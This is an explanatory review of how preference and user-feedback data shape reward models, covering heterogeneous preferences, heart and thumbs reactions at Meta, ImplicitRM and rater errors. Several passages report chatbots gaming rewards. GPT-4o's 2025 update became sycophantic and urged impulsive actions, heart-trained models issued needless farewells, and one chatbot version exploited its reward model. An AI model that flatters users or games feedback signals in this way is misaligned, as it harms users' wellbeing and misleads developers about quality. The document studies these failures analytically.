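*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that if everyone has to share one policy, it should be the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Standard training doesn't find that policy, because it averages people's choices instead of their rewards. For example, if response a is better than response b by 1 for three people and worse by 4 for a fourth, the average reward gap is −0.25, so b should win. But the first three people each choose a 73% of the time and the fourth chooses it 2% of the time, so a wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes another way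 to combine them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices don't reveal the average reward. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even a little information about raters improves the result considerably, and that with unlimited data, feedback from every type of user on each item is enough to find the best policy. A deeper objection is that reward gaps measure how consistently a rater chooses, not how much the answer matters to them. A careless rater has small gaps on everything and would count for less, even on questions where the answer affects them greatly.

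People who favour representation start with the question of who is entitled to decide. Coyne gives the example of jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts each rater's judgement separately and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. Other methods protect whichever group does worst. Chidambaram and colleagues look for the policy that minimises the largest loss to any group, measuring each group's loss against the policy it would have chosen for itself.

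A rule that minimises the largest loss to any group can differ sharply from averaging. Suppose 90% of people rate policy X at 1 and the other 10% rate it at 0, while policy Y gets 0.8 from the majority and 0.6 from the minority. Averaging picks X, with 0.90 against 0.78. Each group would rate its favourite policy at 1, so its loss under any other policy is 1 minus its rating. The largest loss is 1 under X and 0.4 under Y, so the protective rule picks Y. It would still pick Y if the minority were 0.1% of users, so the outcome depends heavily on how finely the developer divides people into groups.

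Personalisation avoids the compromise by giving people different answers. It suits choices of format, which affect nobody else. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the preference for paragraphs or lists, because personalising political or moral content could lead users into echo chambers. Using up to 16 conversations per rater improved predictions of that rater's other choices by at most 1.1% on a standard accuracy measure. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature.

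Personalisation is the least suitable of these approaches for requests that could harm third parties. A user who wants help with a violent plan and dislikes refusals has a clear and stable preference, but the people at risk have no say in that comparison. A developer can follow Coyne's advice to settle the raters' role separately for each quality by letting users choose their own formatting, polling a representative sample about tone, and reserving decisions on dangerous requests for people who are accountable for them.

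## Feedback that users volunteer

Unlike paid raters, who judge whatever the developer shows them, a chatbot's users choose whether to react, and they rarely do. Developers still collect their reactions because they cost almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. Some reactions are explicit, like a thumbs up or a heart emoji. Others, called implicit feedback, are part of ordinary use, like copying an answer, asking for a new one or continuing the conversation. A reaction usually concerns a single response, so a reward model trained on reactions predicts how likely a response is to get one.

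### Approval and the decision to act

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a recorded copy as the product of two hidden variables:

Y = Y* × T.

Let Y* be 1 if the user approves of an answer, T be 1 if the user is inclined to act, and Y be 1 if the user copies the answer. Users copy an answer only when they approve of it and are inclined to act, so Y = Y* × T. If a share p of users approve of an answer and a share e of those users act, then a share p × e of all users copy it.

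Suppose factual answers satisfy 60% of users, and half of those satisfied users copy the answer. Conversational answers satisfy 80%, but only 5% of those satisfied users copy the answer, because few people need a copy of a conversation.

| Kind of answer | Users who approve | Approving users who copy | Answers copied | Uncopied answers that satisfied the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
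| Conversational | 80% | 5% | 4% | 79% |

Ranking kinds of answers by how often users copy them gives the opposite order from ranking them by approval. It is also hard to tell what users thought of an answer they didn't copy. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure will mislabel 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied conversational ones.

How much harm this does depends on why the action rate e varies. During training, a policy's answers to a prompt are compared with one another. If e depends only on the prompt, it scales the scores of all those answers equally, and their order stays correct. The order can be wrong if the policy can raise e by answering differently. For example, a user who writes about a bad day might get either a sympathetic reply or a list of tips. If the sympathetic reply has the conversational rates in the table and the tips have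 the factual ones, the reward model will favour the tips.

Thumbs buttons also let dissatisfied users leave a record, but satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally willing to vote. If 80% of users like an answer, and 1% of them press thumbs up while 4% of the rest press thumbs down, the votes split evenly. This is the selection on the choice described earlier, and here the users do the selecting.

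### Hearts in Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on user reactions at very large scale. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

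Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often sent one as a friendly way to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, to predict whether a message got a heart. On later conversations it had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. They then trained three versions of a chatbot. The reward for each version combined scores from a helpfulness model, weighted 0.7, a safety model, weighted 0.3, and the heart model, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million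 prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Both versions trained on hearts ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. They were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. One of these versions answered a greeting with a farewell, and the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

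Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only the difference between reward scores is meaningful, not the percentage change. If the scores are still on the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The goodbyes are the most noticeable change, but they can explain little of the gain in hearts. The 28% gain is 280 more hearts per million messages. About 21,000 more messages per million contained "bye", and if these received hearts at twice the average rate, they would add only about 21. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The 9.7% gain is less certain than the 28% one. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

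Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. As in a case-control study, this only shifts the intercept, here by about 4.7 on the log-odds scale. A message with a true heart rate of 0.1% gets a predicted rate of 10%, and one with a true rate of 0.2% gets 18%, so the messages stay in the same order.

Users' choices about when to give feedback biased the data before the researchers processed it. A user who has just received a correct answer halfway through a task may be fully satisfied and send nothing. The action rate therefore varies with a message's tone and its place in the conversation, and the reward model learns this variation in its slopes, where rebalancing the data can't remove it. The data is also confounded, because a farewell and a heart are both more likely when a conversation has gone well and is about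 to end. The policy then learned to write farewells in conversations that weren't ending.

The heart model had other weaknesses, as one would expect from this kind of selection. It was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

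### Timing, type of use and mood

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in a different Meta product, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs up and whether the user would continue agreed well with a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. But the researchers concluded that four biases made reaction models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

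Volunteered feedback can be delayed. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and then press thumbs up on the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made that answer possible, but it gets no credit, so the reward model learns to score long answers above clarifying questions.

Users typically press thumbs up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model learns to score flattery highly. The heart study showed the same effect.

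The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies by use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the response. This makes the heart model's AUC of 0.85 less impressive, because it was calculated by comparing messages from different conversations, whereas training the policy requires a reward model that can rank several answers to the same prompt.

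Earlier turns can also affect how a user rates the current reply. A user who is already pleased may press thumbs up on a mediocre reply, and the reward model then gives too much weight to the mood of the conversation, because the earlier mood affects both the reply's tone and the user's reaction.

Nie and colleagues instead used trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used the models that predicted thumbs up and whether users would continue only as additional scores for choosing among candidate responses, then trained the chatbot to imitate the chosen ones. They were cautious because the release of version 12 of their chatbot had failed. That version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. In a live test, users who engaged with it did so 2.9%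 less than with the previous version. Both reward models were trained on annotators' labels, so the failure shows that a chatbot can exploit even a reward model trained on more carefully collected labels, but it is not direct evidence against using thumbs as feedback.

Heart reactions and continued conversation reward a policy for opposite behaviour. Hearts favour a friendly farewell, while continued conversation favours anything that gets the user to write again, whether that is an interesting reply, an unnecessary question, or an answer so poor that the user has to ask again. This conflict suggests that at least one of the signals does not mostly measure approval.

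Measures of continued use can also be skewed by who stops using a product. Nie and colleagues aim to increase engagement, and one of their two measures is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Suppose half of a chatbot's users spend ten minutes a week with it and the other half spend two, for an average of six. If a new version drives away all the light users, the average rises to ten, although nobody uses the chatbot more. The researchers guard against this by also reporting how many people engage.

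Greater use is not necessarily good for the user, either. The technology site The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction, and that the newspaper identified nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Reporters hear about such cases because they are severe, so the cases are poor evidence of how often this happens or how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But they show that people can keep returning to a chatbot while it is harming them.

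### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm and began a full rollback the next day.

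OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

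Besides using thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not estimate how much each contributed, the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than Meta's experiment, in which only the weight on hearts differed between the versions.

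Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. If users press thumbs up for flattery, a test that counts these ratings will favour a flattering model, just as the training did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the user tests look good.

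*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a related pattern in thumbs data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they might lead users to distorted beliefs or to actions at odds with their own values. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users may have preferred them, at least in the short term, or the satisfied users in these conversations may have been especially willing to press the button. The thumbs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a reward model trained on them could learn to favour such conversations in either case.

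### Estimating approval and action together

Wang and colleagues try to correct for self-selection by estimating approval and action at the same time. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that every response belongs to one of four groups. The last column of the table shows how the method applies to the earlier example when the user did not copy a conversational answer.

| Group | User approves | User is inclined to act | Copy recorded | Probability for an uncopied conversational answer |
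|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 79% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20% |

Two small neural networks read the same numerical summary of the prompt and response. One estimates the probability of approval, p, and the other the probability of action, e. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user approved anyway is

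q = p(1 − e) / (1 − pe).

For a copied answer, q is 1. The approval network then minimises

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, with q in place of the label that nobody observed. The action network has a matching loss. Training alternates between calculating q from the current estimates and updating both networks while q stays fixed.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities depend on p, which the method is supposed to find.

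ImplicitRM was tested on three datasets with known labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Every uncopied answer counted as a failure | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as disapproval, which several older methods also do. The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots. An AI judge rated 93% of one chatbot's responses to a set of harmful requests as safe, compared with 84% under the simple method and 91% under the best rival method.

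These experiments simulated user reactions rather than recording real copying. The researchers divided explicit ratings into positive and negative and, according to their description, hid positive labels at random until the desired proportion remained visible. Satisfied users in the simulation therefore acted equally often whatever the response was like. The test does not include the problem in the copying example, where satisfied users act ten times as often on factual answers as on conversational ones.

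When the researchers froze the action network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. This suggests that a wrong action rate worsens the results, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a rate that varies with the text. The simulated users in the safety data approved of harmless responses, but real users often dislike refusals, as the votes on LMArena and the hearts in Meta AI show. Even a perfect estimate of real users' approval might therefore not produce a safer chatbot.

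### What identifies approval separately from action

The data show only the product p × e. In the example, users copy 4% of conversational answers. They could approve of 80% of the answers and copy 5% of those, or approve of 5% and copy 80% of those. More data would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. ImplicitRM does not settle this either, because its two networks have the same input and matching losses, so they could exchange roles and fit the data equally well.

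Medical researchers have the same mathematical problem with diagnoses, because a record contains a diagnosis only if the patient has the condition and a doctor has found it. In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, Weng and Engelhard (2026) simulated 4,000 patients for whom two features determined the condition and two others determined how soon a doctor diagnosed it. A method that tried to correct for missed diagnoses, using all four features to estimate both who had the condition and how soon it would be diagnosed, had an average AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Ordinary regression that treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy reached 0.81. The first method did worse because its two parts tended to swap roles. When the researchers specified which features affected diagnosis, its AUC rose to 0.90, as good as if it had been trained on the true conditions.

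Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) had proposed this restriction, that the action rate must depend on fewer features than approval does, in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. They calculate q the same way as ImplicitRM, but ImplicitRM leaves out the restriction. The restriction may be hard to apply to chatbots, because a developer would have to name in advance the features that affect whether satisfied users react. Meta's researchers found out about "bye" only after collecting the hearts. Weng and Engelhard had a similar difficulty with real medical records. They had converted the records into 256 numbers with no clear individual meaning, so they could not say which of these affected the timing of a diagnosis.

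Another option is to assume a particular mathematical form. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the parameters are identifiable if approval and action both follow logistic functions with different parameters. But the product of the two functions is the same in either order, so a developer would still need outside information to decide which one describes approval. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) uses a similar assumption and lists the specific form as a limitation. There is little reason to expect users' reactions to follow that form exactly.

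A developer could also estimate the action rate from responses that everyone approves of. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) shows that this works if such responses exist for every combination of the features that affect action. Suppose every user is satisfied with a program that passes all of their tests, and 30% of users copy such programs. Satisfied users then copy programs 30% of the time, so if users copy 15% of all programs, 50% are satisfactory. But it's hard to think of a reply to someone in distress that everyone would approve of, so the method works least well in those conversations, which is also where users leave hearts most often.

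The most reliable solution is to get the action rate from outside the data. A hospital may have a protocol that determines which patients get a test, and a developer could learn the rate by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. If that rate is e, each recorded reaction stands for 1/e satisfied users. Bekker and colleagues use this to correct the training data by giving every positive example a weight of 1/e and adding a copy, labelled negative, with a weight of 1 − 1/e, which is below zero.

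In the example, users copy four of 100 conversational answers, and e is 0.05. The four copied answers have a weight of 20 each, or 80 in total. On the negative side, the 96 uncopied answers count as 1 each and the four added examples as −19 each, or −76, which leaves 20. The corrected data therefore contain 80 approvals and 20 disapprovals, as they should. But large weights magnify errors. If the developer believes that e is 0.10 when it is 0.05, the estimated approval falls from 80% to 40%.

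### The case for user feedback

The main argument for using reactions despite these problems is that paid raters are not users. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. A rater who reads a stranger's question about a tax form can judge whether the answer is clear, but the person filling in the form finds out whether the answer works, which guidelines can't fully teach a rater.

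Han and colleagues also found that the heart model predicted changes in how often users gave hearts. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none optimised directly for hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried the versions. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. The model also predicted fairly well for the two versions trained on hearts. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

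These results show that the model can predict hearts, but not that hearts measure approval, because the correlation would be just as high if the versions differed only in how likely satisfied users were to react. For the version with the largest weight, the heart model correctly predicted more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell. The researchers warn that the model, used alone, would put too much emphasis on positive tone.

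The link between hearts and continued use doesn't fill this gap. It is observational, and users who are already enthusiastic may both send more hearts and come back more often. The strongest training also raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, so even if the link were entirely causal, this increase would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

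The lack of paired answers is a less serious problem with reactions. Reactions come from unrelated conversations, so the training data never includes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Han and colleagues imitated this by removing one response from every pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data and labelling the other as good or bad. Accuracy on new pairs fell by only 3%, and with over 100,000 examples the drop became marginal. But a paid rater had judged every response in that dataset, so the experiment didn't test the effect of most users giving no feedback.

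Reactions can still help when they are not the training target. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to inspect a conversation. Users' prompts are useful even without their reactions. Nie and colleagues trained the same chatbot either on recent prompts from users of its latest version or on older prompts from users of earlier versions. In a live test, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. A developer can therefore take users' prompts and have raters judge the answers, including answers to the many users who never press a feedback button.

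## How instructions, interface and working conditions affect the recorded choice

Even if a developer keeps every judgement, errors in the recorded choices can distort the reward. Raters may skim a response, misunderstand the instructions or press the wrong button. The effect depends on whether these errors favour one kind of response.

### Random errors and errors with a direction

Suppose raters press the wrong button in a share ε of comparisons, whichever response they prefer. If a share p of them prefer response a, the share who are recorded as choosing it is

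p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

If raters make random errors 10% of the time (ε = 10%), a 73% preference appears in the data as 68%, and the reward gap falls from 1.0 to 0.77. A 95% preference appears as 86%, and the gap falls from 2.9 to 1.8. Random errors shrink every gap, and large gaps the most, but they don't change which response is ahead unless raters are wrong more than half the time.

Suppose 1,000 people compare a long and a short answer, and would split evenly if they all read carefully. One in five of the 500 who would prefer the short answer misreads it, perhaps taking its brevity for a missing step, and chooses the long one. The dataset then contains 600 choices for the long answer and 400 for the short one, which gives length a reward of 0.41. Selectively keeping labels produced the same false bonus earlier, but here all 1,000 judgements are in the dataset, so counting discarded labels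 would not reveal the error.

Selection on the choice shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair, as long as the inclusion probabilities stay the same, but the shift from misreading depends on how many people prefer each answer. If 90% of people prefer the short answer and one in five of them misreads it, the recorded share falls to 72%, and the log-odds move 1.25 towards the long answer. If only 10% prefer the short answer, the same error rate moves the log-odds just 0.25, because fewer people can make the error. A single correction for length therefore can't repair every pair. The developer has to estimate the error rates, which usually requires measuring the same judgements a second time.

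### Asking the same person again

The simplest way to measure a preference a second time is to repeat the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent errors at the same rate both times, an error rate of 20% would produce this figure, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

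With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been to or from that answer rather than reversals of preference. Participants were less consistent when they had first called a response slightly better than when they had called it much better.

Annotators can also give different scores when they rate the same content more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one annotator had rated identical or nearly identical content twice. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People have little basis for a preference about a routine greeting, but the form still requires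 a number. These figures don't give an error rate for comparisons, because a person's use of the scale can change while their ranking of two responses stays the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the labels in one direction, but part of the link could be arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

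Asking raters to repeat a comparison reveals unstable choices but not consistent errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will make the same choice every time. To detect that kind of error, researchers have to change the conditions under which raters choose.

### Changing the information, the training or the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different conditions while keeping the task the same. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so differences between the groups should reflect how people turned those rules into a choice.

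There are at least two reasonable ways to do this. One is to compare partial return, the points collected along each path. The other is to compare regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win looks good by partial return and bad by regret. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

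- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it. In a follow-up, people learned this in one game and then made their choices in another.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

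| What changed | People per group | Significant shift towards partial return | Significant shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third standard, but this wording significantly shifted choices only towards regret.

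When people's choices matched the intended standard more closely, an algorithm usually learned a better reward function from them. But people trained in the same game to use partial return followed it closely, and the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial return can reveal about the underlying rewards.

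This is good evidence that the display, the training and the question can all change people's choices about a fixed task. It is weak evidence of how large such effects are for chatbots, because people were comparing paths in a game with a known score. The results are also less certain than the significance levels suggest, because the statistical tests compared individual choices, and in most groups only nine or ten people made them.

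Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment where people compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave participants material that either raised or lowered their confidence in the car's ability. These beliefs significantly affected which driving behavior participants preferred. A rater who thinks a chatbot is unreliable might similarly prefer a cautious answer that another rater finds evasive.

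In practice, written guidelines often determine what a label means. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, raters mark a response as "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. They also use this grade for major differences in readability and formatting. Raters who reward formatting are therefore following the guidelines, and a developer who wants less emphasis on formatting would do better to change the guidelines than to look for careless raters.

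### Order, layout and opening words

If raters habitually favour the left-hand response, developers can randomise the order or, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, add a term for this habit to the Bradley-Terry model. But layout also affects which parts of a response raters read, and randomising the order doesn't make them read the parts they skip.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 online workers questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. On average, people gave most attention to the early part of a response. When two responses appeared side by side, they focused on the opening words of the right-hand one, but around the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand response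 faster.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded reading more directly. They showed 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF to 300 people, three for each pair, and blurred the text except where the reader placed the mouse. Readers disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. They went back to reread something in 54% of cases, most often the response they then chose. Uncovering blurred text takes effort, so the method itself may have encouraged some of the skipping.

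When raters skip the end of a response, errors there are penalized less. Suppose 90% of raters who notice a serious mistake choose the other response, while those who miss it split evenly. If every rater sees the mistake, the other response has a reward advantage of 2.2. If 40% stop reading before they reach it, the other response wins only 74% of the time, and its advantage falls to about 1.05. The same mistake in the first sentence would carry nearly the full penalty.

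In part of Chang and colleagues' study, workers saw one response at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They preferred the current response in 70% of these annotations. If order alone caused this, appearing second would add 0.85 to a response's log-odds of being preferred. But the two responses answered successive questions in a conversation, so the later answers may have been more useful, either because users asked better questions as they learned about the topic or because the chatbot made good use of the earlier exchange.

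In one study, workers seldom gave different scores to the responses within a session when they used a five-point scale, so the researchers added a comparison between successive responses. The scores suggested little difference, but workers strongly favoured the newer response in the comparisons, so the format of the question can greatly affect what the data appear to show. Randomising the order of the responses can't establish whether workers favoured the newer one because it came later, since the second question often depends on the first answer. To test this, researchers would have to show two answers to the same question one after the other in random order.

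### A second look at suspect labels

Researchers can find out how often recorded choices in an existing dataset are wrong by asking new people to judge the same pairs. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, using a statistical method to identify suspicious labels.

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a set of test comparisons would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. For training comparison i it is

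influence of i = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i).

∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, which measures how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. ∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on the test comparisons, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the influence is positive, the comparison makes the reward model worse on the test set.

The test set determines which labelling bias the method targets. To find labels that favoured length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. To find labels that favoured flattery or agreement, they used 171 in which the preferred response was helpful and not sycophantic. In each case, they trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons, picked the 100 with the most harmful influence, and drew another 100 at random. Four people, including two of the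 study's authors, then chose the more helpful and honest response in each pair, or declared a tie, without knowing the original label.

| Comparisons rechecked | New judges chose the other response | New judges agreed with the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 at random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

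Min and colleagues call the pairs in the first column of numbers "mislabelled", which means only that the new judges preferred the other response. The original rater may have pressed the intended button and might make the same choice again. In the sycophancy experiment, the new judges rejected a third of the randomly chosen labels, which suggests that ordinary disagreement accounts for many of the "mislabelled" pairs.

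The difference between flagged and random pairs is more informative, at 34 points for length and 22 for sycophancy. Some of the published examples look like plain mistakes by the original raters. When a user asked whom to call after being locked out of a car, the rater preferred a response about using an app to get a jump-start, which wouldn't open the door, to a short suggestion to try the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Still, the judges could see how long each response was, and the two authors knew the purpose of the study, so they may have favoured short, neutral answers themselves.

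The results also don't show how common length errors are, because the flagged pairs are the 100 most suspicious of 15,000. The labels that the method flags also depend on the test set, so a developer who uses it has to decide in advance what good judgements look like. In another test, the researchers deliberately flipped some labels to favour longer responses. The method ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an unflipped one 80% of the time with the concise test set, but only 20% of the time with a test set in which the longer response was the better one.

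### Time, facts and AI assistance

The mistaken answers in Anthropic's data may mean that raters lacked the time or means to check facts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that people who find an answer hard to evaluate, or are too tired to care, may assume that longer is better. This error would create a reward for length, but the document does not measure it.

Evidence on time pressure is weak. de Langis and colleagues found that raters agreed less on pairs that took them longer to read, and agreed more when they reread the responses. Difficult pairs probably both take longer to read and divide raters more, so the finding on reading time doesn't imply that faster work is better. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give the same pairs to different raters under randomly assigned time limits.

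Checking facts is slow, and requiring workers to do it doesn't guarantee that they agree. In a small test, Chang and colleagues paid workers $1.60 or $2 for a task that took about ten minutes. Workers picked one claim from each response, searched the internet for it and pasted in the evidence. Two workers judged each response, and their judgements of factual accuracy had a correlation of only 0.33 for one set of responses and 0.15 for the other. One likely reason is that the two workers could check different claims, so a response with one false statement could pass one check and fail the other.

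Some developers give raters evidence to use when judging responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform that shows raters reference notes retrieved for each question. Raters first score each response separately for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the two. The notes should help raters who would otherwise guess, although the paper reports no comparison with an ordinary interface. The platform also shows raters an analysis of what the user wanted, generated by the policy. If this analysis is wrong, raters may accept it and approve answers based on the same mistake.

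Raters may also consult AI tools without telling anyone. Suppose people are evenly split between a long and a short answer, but 30% of raters paste both into a chatbot and record its choice, and the chatbot picks the long one 80% of the time. The long answer then wins 59% of the recorded comparisons, for a false bonus of 0.36. *DIAL* lists known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Raters who use the same chatbot would also share its errors, so their agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they are. Few studies have directly measured how often preference raters consult AI tools.

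### The rater-state hypothesis

Collecting more labels doesn't average out errors that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that psychological strain could cause such errors. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material might come to prefer responses that comfort immediately, validate unconditionally and delay practical advice. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no direct data on preference raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

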